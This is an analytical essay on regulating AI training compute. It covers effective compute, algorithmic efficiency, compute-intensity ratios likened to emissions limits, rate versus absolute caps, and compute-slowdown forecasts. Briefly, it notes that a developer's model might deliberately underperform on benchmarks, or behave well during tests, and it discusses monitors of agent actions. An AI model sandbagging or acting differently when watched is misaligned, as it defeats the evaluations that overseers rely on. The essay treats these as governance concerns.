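Using one model to train another makes efficiency hard to define. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model called BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. If only the small model's compute counts, distillation made training about 33 times as efficient. But DistilBERT could not have been trained without BERT, and training both took 3% more compute than training BERT alone.

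Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models where they can identify them, because they want to know how a model's own training compute relates to its capability. MIRI includes them because future developers will also be able to distill existing models. Each choice suits its purpose, but only MIRI's suits a regulator who wants to know how soon others could match a dangerous model. Savings from distillation are a poor guide to efficiency at the frontier, since the best model has no better model to learn from.

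The different treatment of data may help explain some odd results in the study by Mertens and colleagues. They estimate that Microsoft's models use compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek's. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic text, and the models' compute totals exclude the compute used to generate that text.

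### Deriving effective compute

The formula for effective compute, A × C, follows from the definition of efficiency. If today's methods need only 1/A as much compute as those of a base year, a training run that uses C FLOP today is worth A × C FLOP in the base year. Between any two years,

(A₂ × C₂) / (A₁ × C₁) = (A₂ / A₁) × (C₂ / C₁)

so the growth factors multiply. The earlier example, with fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, gave 15-fold growth in one year. If both rates continued, effective compute would grow 225-fold in two years and 3,375-fold in three.

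*From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits growth in physical compute into compute per dollar, which grows 1.5-fold a year, and spending, which grows 2.5-fold. Multiplying these by threefold annual growth in efficiency gives 11.25-fold annual growth in effective compute, which the paper rounds down to 10. With the sixfold estimate of efficiency growth that the paper also mentions, the result would be 22.5.

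Simple multiplication assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls that assumption wrong in light of the results from Gundlach and colleagues, and offers an extreme alternative:

effective compute = min(A, C) × C

With A and C in suitable units, suppose a company has 10 units of compute and improves its methods from 5 to 10. Its effective compute doubles from 50 to 100. Improving the methods again, to 20, leaves effective compute at 100 until the company gets more compute. If it then doubles its compute to 20, its effective compute rises to 400. The true relationship probably lies between the two formulas, but nobody has tested where at the scale of current frontier models.

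### How uncertainty carries over into a limit

Any error in A becomes an error of the same size in effective compute, and the errors compound over time. If a 2023 law capped training runs at 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute, in 2023 units, the physical compute it allowed three years later would depend on how fast efficiency had grown.

| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | A after three years | Largest run allowed (FLOP) |
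|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 3-fold | 27 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 6-fold | 216 | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 10²⁵ |
| 20-fold | 8,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 60-fold | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10²² |

If efficiency doubled each year, the estimated training run for GPT-6 Astra would be legal, but if it grew tenfold a year, even a run half the size of GPT-4's would be illegal. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of efficiency growth from threefold to 60-fold a year, and the runs allowed at those two rates differ by a factor of 8,000. A regulator could reset the base year annually to give errors less time to build up, but it would then have to decide each year how to convert the old limit into the new units.

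Once a model exists, a regulator could estimate its effective compute from its capability, without knowing how fast efficiency has grown. In the equation from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, two models' effective compute differs by a factor of e^(difference in capability/k), regardless of their physical compute. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, scores 1.05 more than GPT-4. With the average k, that makes its effective compute about 520 times GPT-4's, but the figure is about 190 with k from Llama 2 and about 6,300 with k from Llama 3.1. Effective compute calculated this way is just a capability score converted into FLOP using a very uncertain conversion factor, so a regulator might as well limit the score itself.

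### A trigger for safety tests

Companies have used effective compute mainly to decide when to test their models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for them whenever it more than doubled. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

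If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it quadruples about every six months and grows sixfold about every eight. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, effective compute grows 50-fold a year and quadruples in a little over four months. A company that underestimated its efficiency gains would therefore test too late. Epoch AI notes that the threefold annual gain from post-training in Anthropic's policy was an "informal estimate" with no supporting reasoning.

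Still, effective compute works better as a testing trigger than as a long-term cap, because the steps are small. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, a fourfold increase corresponds to between 0.17 and 0.28 points, depending on which of the three estimates of k is used, compared with the 1.05 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. An error of that size shifts the date of a company's tests by a few months at most, if capabilities keep improving at their recent pace.

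Heim and Koessler reached a similar conclusion in 2024. They considered effective compute suitable inside companies, which have the models and experimental results needed to estimate it, but recommended against using it in regulation. Researchers had not agreed on which measure of performance to use, or on whether to measure it before or after post-training. An effective-compute figure based on a benchmark also has the benchmark's weaknesses, including the possibility that a developer deliberately makes its model underperform. Regulators might need access to trade secrets to check the figure, and publishing it could show competitors how far a company's methods had advanced.

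Heim and Koessler thought a standard set of benchmarks could one day make effective compute the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. Epoch AI's index now provides something like that set, but does not solve the problem of converting scores into compute. Effective compute could be most useful to a regulator before a training run, when no capability score exists yet. At that stage the developer knows C but has to forecast A, and outsiders have little way to check the forecast.

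## Choosing the denominator

Environmental regulators often limit a ratio, such as a car's fuel use per kilometre or a country's emissions per unit of economic output, instead of a total. The equivalent for AI is compute intensity, which is compute divided by the capability a developer gets from it. Whether that ratio rises or falls in a given year depends heavily on which measure of capability goes in the denominator.

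### Why total compute cancels out

Suppose a regulator measures capability by effective compute, A × C. Then

compute intensity = C / (A × C) = 1 / A

Total compute, C, appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and leaves only the inverse of algorithmic efficiency. The ratio therefore falls whenever efficiency rises, however much compute a developer uses. Here are three developers that each triple their efficiency in a year.

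| Growth in compute | Compute ÷ effective compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | Falls to a third | 3 times as much |
| Fivefold | Falls to a third | 15 times as much |
| Thousandfold | Falls to a third | 3,000 times as much |

A limit on the ratio of compute to efficiency could never stop a developer from training a larger model. It would only require better methods, which make the frontier advance faster. If the indicator instead multiplied compute by efficiency, efficiency gains would raise the product and count against the limit.

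This derivation assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. If they help more in larger runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, a developer could improve its ratio just by training a larger model. In the extreme formula from the last section, where effective compute is min(A, C) × C, a developer that is short of compute has an intensity of 1/C, so doubling its compute would halve the ratio.

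Most capability scores instead grow roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, a fifteenfold increase in effective compute adds about 0.45 points. If the first model in the example year scored 1.60, as GPT-4 did, the second would score about 2.05. The developer used five times as much compute for the second model, so compute per point rose 3.9-fold. If the regulator divided by effective compute instead of the score, compute intensity would fall by two-thirds over the same year.

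### Scales that allow division

Dividing by a score is also questionable because a score may have no true zero. The zero of the Celsius scale, for example, is just the freezing point of water, so a day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, on which only differences are meaningful. Weight and distance have a true zero, so they form ratio scales, and it makes sense to call one object twice as heavy as another.

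The Epoch Capabilities Index is an interval scale, and Epoch AI warns that its absolute values are "meaningless by themselves". In one Epoch AI table, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5 took 1.5 times as much compute as GPT-4.

| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Compute per unit of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index as published | 125.8 | 150.0 | Up 26% |
| Index minus 77.4 | 48.4 | 72.6 | No change |
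| Index minus 100 | 25.8 | 50.0 | Down 23% |
| Doubling every 5 points | 1 | 28.6 | Down 95% |

The first three rows contain the same information, since the models are 24.2 points apart in each. Epoch AI could just as well have set its reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, and compute per point would then have fallen rather than risen. A developer that wanted a good result could choose a zero point that produced one.

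The last row relies on Epoch AI's observation that, when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Dividing compute by a time horizon is legitimate because the horizon has a true zero, and measuring it in hours instead of minutes doesn't change how models compare. But the result depends on the chosen success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 50% and a shorter one at 80%, so if the two models had used equal compute, Claude Opus 4.5 would have had the lower compute intensity at 50% and the higher at 80%.

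A regulator can still use an interval scale by working with differences, such as the number of points the frontier gained this year compared with last year. These differences are also uncertain. In another Epoch AI table, GPT-4 scores 126.2, with a range from 120.8 to 130.1, so it could be anywhere from 20 to 29 points behind GPT-5.

### When prices per capability disagree

Prices are the best real-world evidence of how much the choice of denominator matters, because developers publish what they charge but rarely disclose how much compute their models use to answer questions.

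*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the cost of reaching a given benchmark score changed, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It calculates the cost of running three benchmarks on many models by multiplying the tokens each model used by the price per token at the time. The estimate includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

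| What the buyer gets | Yearly change in cost | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed score on advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3-fold fall | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| A fixed score on competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7-fold fall | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| A fixed score on software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7-fold fall | 0.7 to 32.2 |
| The best score available at the time | 3- to 18-fold rise | Not given |

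The price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell sharply, but the best performance became much more expensive because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the cost of the best score rises tenfold. On the science questions, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending.

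The software estimate uses only 13 data points, and its range includes the possibility that the price rose. Each benchmark has only five to seven record-setting models, so the 3- to 18-fold rise is a rough description of a few releases.

Prices can also fall without a fall in compute. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models whose weights anyone can download and run, reasoning that competition should keep the price of running them close to cost. They also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, about 1.4-fold a year. That left an efficiency gain of about 3.2-fold on the science benchmark and 3.3-fold on mathematics. The unadjusted price fell more than twice as fast on mathematics as on science, but nearly all of the difference came from what they interpret as shrinking profit margins. A regulator who used prices to track compute intensity would have mistaken those shrinking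 margins for technical progress.

One could instead divide by tokens. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale similar to Epoch AI's. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of models already on sale fell by about 7% a year, while the average price of the models on offer rose. But new models were more capable and cost about as much as the ones they surpassed. After adjusting for capability, Zhu finds that the price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% range from 10% to 59%.

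That is only a 1.7-fold fall each year, far less than the five- to tenfold fall in the cost of a fixed benchmark score. Zhu averages over all the models on sale, whereas the benchmark study follows the cheapest ones. This difference can't fully explain the gap, since even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell in price by only 37% to 57% a year. Measuring price per token rather than per task probably doesn't explain it either, because newer models tend to use more tokens for each task, which should make the price per task fall more slowly than the price per token. The studies also cover different periods and use different methods, and it isn't clear how much each difference contributes.

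Most buyers care about completed tasks, but the evidence on price per task is weaker still. Zhu published a result in August 2026 but withdrew it in the November revision, because the data don't show whether the price is falling or rising. One of the three series suggests an increase of 36% a year, with a range from a 46% fall to a more than fourfold rise. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls thirteenfold each year. Zhu can't test that estimate, because the data cover only 14 of the 87 models it depends on.

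Zhu's most important finding for a regulator is that the capability scale ranks models more reliably than it measures the distances between them, and a ratio depends on those distances. Ten benchmarks connect the scores of older and newer models, and six of them showed signs that developers might have trained newer models on the questions. Removing those six hardly affected the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998). But with one way of handling measurement error, it changed the distances enough to shrink the estimated yearly fall in price from 59% to 32%.

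### What emissions limits have in common with compute limits

Climate economists have studied ratio limits for decades. In *Absolute versus intensity-based emission caps*, Ellerman and Sue Wing (2003) compare a fixed limit on emissions with a limit on emissions relative to output, and note that environmental regulators use ratio limits much more widely. Sue Wing, Ellerman and Song show in *Absolute vs. Intensity Limits for CO2 Emission Control* that the choice wouldn't matter if governments could predict emissions and GDP with certainty.

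Suppose a government expects a GDP of $1 trillion and wants to limit emissions to 500 million tonnes. It can cap the total or set a limit of 0.5 kilograms per dollar of GDP, and the two are equivalent if the forecast is correct. If GDP is 10% higher than expected, the ratio allows 550 million tonnes. If GDP is 10% lower, the ratio allows only 450 million tonnes and is stricter than the absolute limit. The absolute limit makes emissions predictable but leaves the cost of compliance uncertain, while the ratio mostly does the reverse.

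Newell and Pizer, in *Indexed regulation*, point out that policymakers often have to choose between types of quantity limit, rather than between a limit and a tax. Their condition for preferring a limit that moves with GDP follows from a short calculation. Let v be the typical percentage by which the best level of emissions, judged in hindsight, differs from its forecast. Let w be the same for GDP, and ρ the correlation between the two. A fixed limit is typically wrong by v. A limit proportional to GDP has an error whose square is on average

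v² + w² − 2ρvw

This is smaller than v² when w / (ρv) is less than 2. If v is 5%, w is 4% and the correlation is 0.8, indexing cuts the typical error from 5% to 3%. With a correlation of 0.3, it raises the error to 5.4%. Newell and Pizer found that the better choice varies by country. A government can also index partially, and Jotzo and Pezzey derive a rule for how much. With the correlation of 0.3, the best limit would rise by just under 0.4% for each extra 1% of GDP.

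A ratio is a weak long-term limit because the total can keep rising while the ratio falls. If an economy grows 5% a year and cuts its emissions per unit of output by 3%, its emissions still rise by nearly 2%. China's national emissions trading system began with an intensity-based cap, and Asia Society's *The Transition From an Intensity to an Absolute Emissions Cap* describes a gradual move to an absolute cap to meet the country's climate targets, with a period in which both apply.

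The argument about uncertainty does carry over to AI. Nobody knows how efficient training will be in three years, so a fixed compute limit could turn out far too loose or too strict. Indexing the limit to efficiency would help, but it has to move in the opposite direction from an emissions limit indexed to GDP. If a regulator wants effective compute to stay below some level K, the physical compute it can allow is

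C ≤ K / A

so the allowance shrinks as methods improve. A limit on compute per unit of capability would do the opposite and give a developer more compute as its models became more capable.

Indexing to A does better than a fixed limit only if the regulator can measure efficiency more accurately than it could have forecast it, a condition like Newell and Pizer's. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from threefold to 60-fold, so it is far from certain that the condition would be met.

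### Where the comparison breaks down

A power station that halves its emissions per kilowatt-hour and sells the same amount of electricity does half as much damage to the climate. But if a developer halves the compute it needs for a given capability and then uses as much compute as before in a training run, it doubles its effective compute. The run uses the same amount of electricity and produces a more capable, possibly more dangerous model.

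Dividing by capability treats all capability as a benefit. In climate policy, GDP is not itself the hazard, but AI capability is both the benefit and a source of the hazard. A model that is better at finding software flaws is more useful both to the people who repair them and to the people who exploit them.

Output-based limits encourage companies to produce more, because extra output earns them a larger allowance. In *Output and Attribute-Based Carbon Regulation Under Uncertainty*, Kellogg calls this problem well known but shows that such standards can still do better than a flat limit when demand is uncertain. According to the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, an emissions cap does better still if it is indexed to something companies can't influence, such as fuel prices or GDP. An AI developer does influence the capability of its own models, so under an intensity limit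 it could earn the right to use more compute by building a more capable model, which is what the limit was supposed to restrain.

The ratio might still be useful to someone whose only concern is wasted electricity. Even then, it is a poor guide to the total.

### Why efficiency may not reduce total use

Greater efficiency can increase the total use of a resource, because people want more of something when it gets cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose the price of an AI task falls in proportion to the compute it needs, and that each 1% fall in price raises the number of tasks by about e%. If efficiency improves by a factor of A, the number of tasks grows by A^e and the compute per task falls to 1/A, so total compute changes by a factor of

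A^(e − 1)

If efficiency triples, total compute falls by 42% when e is 0.5, stays the same when e is 1, and rises by 73% when e is 1.5.

Electricity use also depends on the chips' energy efficiency, and it can rise even when both efficiency measures improve. If the number of tasks grows tenfold while each task needs a third of the operations, and chips do 25% more operations per unit of energy, data centres use about 2.7 times as much electricity.

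Computing capacity has broadly grown even as AI has become more efficient. OpenAI's capacity, measured in gigawatts, grew roughly tenfold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, while the cost of a fixed level of performance fell several-fold a year. More efficient chips didn't reduce the number companies bought either. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, even though each new chip provided roughly 20% more computing power on average.

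None of this proves that efficiency caused the growth. OpenAI might have gained most of its new users without any fall in cost, and investors paid for data centres partly because they expected much better models. The figure in gigawatts covers training as well as inference, and it measures capacity, not the electricity the company used. Above all, nobody can observe how much power AI would need today if efficiency had not improved. It might have been less, because fewer people would have wanted such expensive models, or more, because each answer would have used much more energy.

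*The Price of Progress* reports that the average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose across the models studied, even though the price of reaching any given score fell. Gundlach and colleagues believe that demand for larger models and longer reasoning offset the savings. This suggests a rebound in the compute used per task, but benchmark runs don't measure how many tasks customers bought.

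A better test would be how much more people use an unchanged model after its developer cuts the price. Zhu found that the prices of existing models change little, so such cuts seem to be uncommon.

### How efficiency spreads capability and advances the frontier

Greater efficiency has an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment over time, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields better performance. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) described both effects for training data, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applied the idea to compute.

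Their model has two steps. Hardware turns an investment of i dollars into compute, and algorithms turn the compute into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h stands for how many operations a dollar buys and f_a for how much performance those operations yield. Both improve over time. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

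Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability would cost $3 billion today and no developer spends more than $1 billion. If budgets stay the same, how soon each developer can afford it depends on how fast the cost falls.

| Training budget | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| $100 million | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
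| $10 million | 5.2 years | 2.5 years |

The largest developer reaches a given capability first. Society then has about two years to prepare before developers with a tenth of the budget catch up, or one year if costs fall tenfold a year. In general, the delay is ln(10) / ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which the cost falls each year. By the time the smaller developers reach this capability, the largest one has developed something better, since the performance effect benefits every developer.

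Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest investors can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, and that governments need to use that time to build defences. Like Fist and Khan, they are more hopeful about such defences in cybersecurity than in biotechnology.

The delay could be longer or shorter than the table suggests. Leading developers have extended their lead by raising their budgets faster than others and, in some cases, by keeping their best methods secret. The lead shrinks when useful performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a large budget can hardly do better than a student. And if a developer releases a model's weights, or a thief takes them, others don't have to pay for training.

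The model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods, which looks doubtful now that some Claude models have advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability may not be the one with the largest training run, so oversight that covers only the developers that use the most compute could miss it.

### Matching indicators to concerns

Because efficiency has these different effects, no single ratio can track all the concerns about AI development. Each needs its own indicator.

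| Concern | Indicator | Sign of trouble | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource use | Total energy used in a year | It rises | Doesn't show what the computing was for |
| Spread of dangerous capability | Lowest cost of reaching a fixed dangerous level | It falls | Can drop overnight after a leak or release |
| Risk at the frontier | Capability of the best model, including internal ones, or effective compute | It rises | Doesn't account for safeguards |

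Compute per unit of capability isn't in the table, but it is closely related to the indicator for spread, and a fall in that indicator is bad news.

To define the cost of a dangerous capability, a regulator should first choose a level of capability that corresponds to something harmful, such as breaking into a realistic test network without help, rather than a score on a general benchmark. The regulator should then look for the cheapest way to reach that level, which may be to train, distil or download a model. Once a sufficiently capable model can be downloaded, only the cost of running it matters.

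Average rates of price decline are little help with this because the rates vary so widely. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed performance milestone fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctorate-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Prices seem to fall fastest for the most advanced capabilities, which are presumably the ones regulators worry about.

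Effective compute is mainly useful for assessing frontier risk before a training run, and a capability score is mainly useful afterwards. There is no reason to divide either measure by the compute used, because a model that can design a dangerous virus is no safer if its training used more compute.

### Capability relative to safety progress

The ratio of capability to progress in safety comes closer to what people mean by development pressure. A steep rise in capability would be much less worrying if safeguards improved as fast as models did. But nobody has a unit for measuring progress in safety.

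Spending on safety is the easiest candidate for the denominator. One measure is the share of research compute that goes to safety, which Anthropic has published for a single week. The share has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. But it measures effort, and a company could double it without making its models any safer. Counting researchers or published papers has the same weakness.

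Results would be better, but they are hard to compare over time. If Anthropic's monitors blocked a smaller share of agent decisions next year, the agents might be behaving better or the monitors might be missing more. A test with a known set of attacks would avoid this ambiguity because the tester would know how many the safeguards should have stopped. But safeguards that stop 99% of last year's attacks may stop far fewer of those that next year's models invent. A fixed test would therefore become easier relative to real attacks, and if testers kept making it harder, scores from different years would not be comparable.

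Even an agreed safety score would probably be an interval scale, with an arbitrary zero. Suppose the frontier rises from 150 to 165 on the Epoch index while safety rises from 40 to 50 on some new index. Capability per point of safety falls by 12%, which looks like an improvement. If 100 is first subtracted from the capability scores, the ratio rises by 4%.

Time may be a more practical unit. A regulator could specify a safeguard for each dangerous capability, such as a monitor that catches 99% of a fresh set of simulated attacks by the model. It could then record how many months before or after the capability appeared the safeguard passed its test. These gaps can be compared across years, and nobody has to score safety as a whole. People would still have to agree on which safeguard is good enough for each capability, and they currently have little basis for agreeing when a model might deliberately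 behave well during tests.

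## How absolute, rate and share limits diverge

A regulator has to choose the form of a limit as well as the indicator. An absolute limit caps an amount, such as the FLOP in one training run. A rate limit caps how much that amount may grow in a year, and a share limit caps the fraction of a company's compute that goes to one use. A regulator could set all three to allow the same training run on the day a law takes effect, but they would later allow different runs because hardware and methods keep improving.

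### Three rules applied to one example

Suppose that, without a limit, compute would keep growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, as in the earlier illustrative example. The table gives effective compute as a multiple of its starting level.

| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Physical compute in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 15 | 225 | 3,375 | 125 |
| Compute may not grow | 3 | 9 | 27 | 1 |
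| Compute may double each year | 6 | 36 | 216 | 8 |
| Effective compute may quadruple each year | 4 | 16 | 64 | 2.4 |

A freeze on compute slows the frontier's advance without halting it. The frontier still moves as far as a 27-fold increase in compute would once have moved it, but developers take about two and a half years to reach the level they would otherwise reach in one.

Now suppose efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold.

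| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Physical compute in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 30 | 900 | 27,000 | 125 |
| Compute may not grow | 6 | 36 | 216 | 1 |
| Compute may double each year | 12 | 144 | 1,728 | 8 |
| Effective compute may quadruple each year | 4 | 16 | 64 | 0.3 |

The limit on effective compute is now stricter than the freeze. Better methods alone would multiply effective compute by six each year, so developers have to cut the physical compute in their largest run by a third each year to stay within a fourfold increase.

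The limit on effective compute gives the same result in both tables only if the regulator knows the true rate of efficiency growth. If the regulator believed that efficiency grew threefold when it actually grew sixfold, effective compute would reach 512 in the third year instead of 64.

### When one rule is stricter than another

Let *r* be the factor by which a rule lets compute grow each year (1 for a freeze), *q* the factor by which another rule lets effective compute grow, and *a* the actual yearly gain in efficiency. The compute rule lets effective compute grow by *r* × *a*, so the effective-compute rule is stricter when

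a > q / r

With *q* = 4, the effective-compute rule is stricter than a freeze if efficiency grows more than fourfold a year, and stricter than the doubling rule if it grows more than twofold. Published estimates fall on both sides of fourfold, so it is unclear whether a freeze would be stricter.

An absolute limit usually leaves some room for growth at first. If a law caps training runs at ten times the current largest one and compute grows fivefold a year, the cap has no effect for about 1.4 years and then stops further growth. A rule that lets compute double each year restricts developers immediately, but after 3.3 years it allows more compute than the cap. The two limits are equal after ln(*H*) / ln(*r*) years, where *H* is the ratio of the cap to the starting level and *r* is the yearly growth factor the rate limit allows. In this example, someone who expects dangerous models within two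 years should prefer the rate limit, while someone who expects them in five should prefer the cap.

The compute a rate limit allows also depends on where growth starts. If a developer doubles the size of its training run just before the law takes effect, its limit in every later year can be twice what it would otherwise have been. A new company has no earlier run to grow from, so it needs a separate allowance. The regulator also has to decide whether unused growth carries over. If it does, a developer that skips a year under the doubling rule can quadruple its compute the next year.

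*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, makes a theoretical case for limiting the speed of development. In its model, society can learn about a technology either by developing it further, which is risky because development is irreversible, or by waiting, which delays any benefits. Restraint now preserves the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that an adaptive speed limit works well regardless of how the developer learns or what it wants. This supports a rate limit that the regulator revises as evidence arrives, but not a fixed rate such as doubling each year. It also doesn't settle whether the limit should apply to compute or to capability.

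### If efficiency depends on compute

So far the example has assumed that efficiency improves at the same pace whatever happens to compute. But researchers need compute to test new methods, so a limit on compute could slow efficiency gains too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

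The left side is how fast efficiency, A, improves. E is experimental compute, λ is how much additional experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, the same experiments would always bring the same percentage gain, while if β is 1, they bring the same absolute gain, which is a smaller percentage as A grows.

Suppose a regulator freezes E. The equation becomes dA/dt = k × A^(1−β), where k is a constant. By the chain rule, A^β then changes at the rate

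β × A^(β−1) × dA/dt = βk

This rate is constant, so A^β grows only linearly. If A starts at 1,

A = (1 + βkt)^(1/β)

An initial pace of threefold a year means that k is ln 3, or about 1.1.

| Efficiency with experimental compute frozen | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling regardless | 3 | 9 | 27 | 59,049 |
| β = 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 42 |
| β = 1 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 12 |

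In this model, a freeze comes much closer to a halt. Over three years, the choice of β matters less than the choice between this model and steady tripling.

A limit on growth also becomes stricter. In the model, efficiency's long-run growth rate is λ/β times that of experimental compute. For efficiency to triple while compute grows fivefold, λ/β must be ln 3 / ln 5, or about 0.68. If experimental compute always grows in step with training compute, effective compute in the third year is as follows.

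| Rule | Efficiency keeps tripling | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute may not grow | 27 | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| Compute may double each year | 216 | 92 | 66 |
| Effective compute may quadruple each year | 64 | 64 | 64 |

When compute doubles each year, efficiency growth gradually falls to about 1.6-fold a year, so effective compute grows only about 3.2-fold a year. The doubling rule therefore ends up stricter than the quadrupling rule, unlike in the original example. The order reverses after a little over three years if β is 1, and after more than six if β is 0.5.

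These results depend on limiting experiments, which a cap on individual training runs would not do. Under such a cap, a developer could put all its new chips into experiments, and efficiency might improve as fast as before. If the total stock of chips were frozen instead, a developer could still train a much larger model by pausing its experiments. Epoch AI similarly argued that during a natural slowdown in hardware, a developer could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger fraction of its chips for training.

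### Forecasts from the compute-slowdown model

Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to METR's 50% time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and observe that both the horizon and R&D compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Together with the research model, this implies that

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon also halves. "Halving" here means that each doubling takes twice as long, so fivefold growth a year becomes about 2.2-fold, and a horizon that doubled every seven months doubles every 14.

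To estimate γ, they compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, as the *Rosetta Stone* paper did with model families. They estimated it at 0.454, which means ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They put λ/β at about 0.95, based on an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Their model also implies that efficiency has improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range from about twofold to 37-fold.

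The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. The delays grow if additional training compute helps less at larger scales, in which case a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

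The evidence that compute drives this progress is limited. Any two quantities that grow at constant rates stay in a fixed relationship, whether or not one causes the other. The comparison within model families is better evidence, but it covers only the effect of training compute and doesn't test whether fewer experiments would slow the discovery of better methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two families are too few to settle the question, and that the gains from compute seem to level off slightly in the largest models. Horizons also grew faster in 2024 and early 2025 with no matching acceleration in frontier training compute, which is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality.

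### Whether AI researchers could replace experiments

In the model, experimental compute is the only input to research. As its designers note, this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep speeding up AI research without additional hardware.

They also try a version in which progress depends on both compute and researchers. With their estimates for OpenAI, researchers account for about two-thirds of the combined input. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year.

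AI systems that do research could multiply much faster than human staff. On the same estimates, if research labour grew tenfold a year while experimental compute stayed constant, efficiency would still improve about 4.3-fold a year, compared with only 1.3-fold if human staff grew at OpenAI's pace.

A freeze on chips would also restrict the number of AI researchers, since they run on chips. But better methods could let a company run more of them on the same hardware. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency. If α is the weight of researchers in the combined input, the model becomes

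dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β + αλ)

Progress accelerates without limit if αλ is greater than β. The estimated αλ/β for OpenAI is 0.64, so progress still slows under a freeze, but less than before. With β = 1 and an initial pace of threefold a year, efficiency reaches about 8.7 in the third year instead of 4.3. The estimate would have to be about 57% higher for progress to keep accelerating, which is possible given how little data there is. On the other hand, the formula assumes that more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. If researchers mostly wait for chips to test their ideas, adding AI researchers would help much less.

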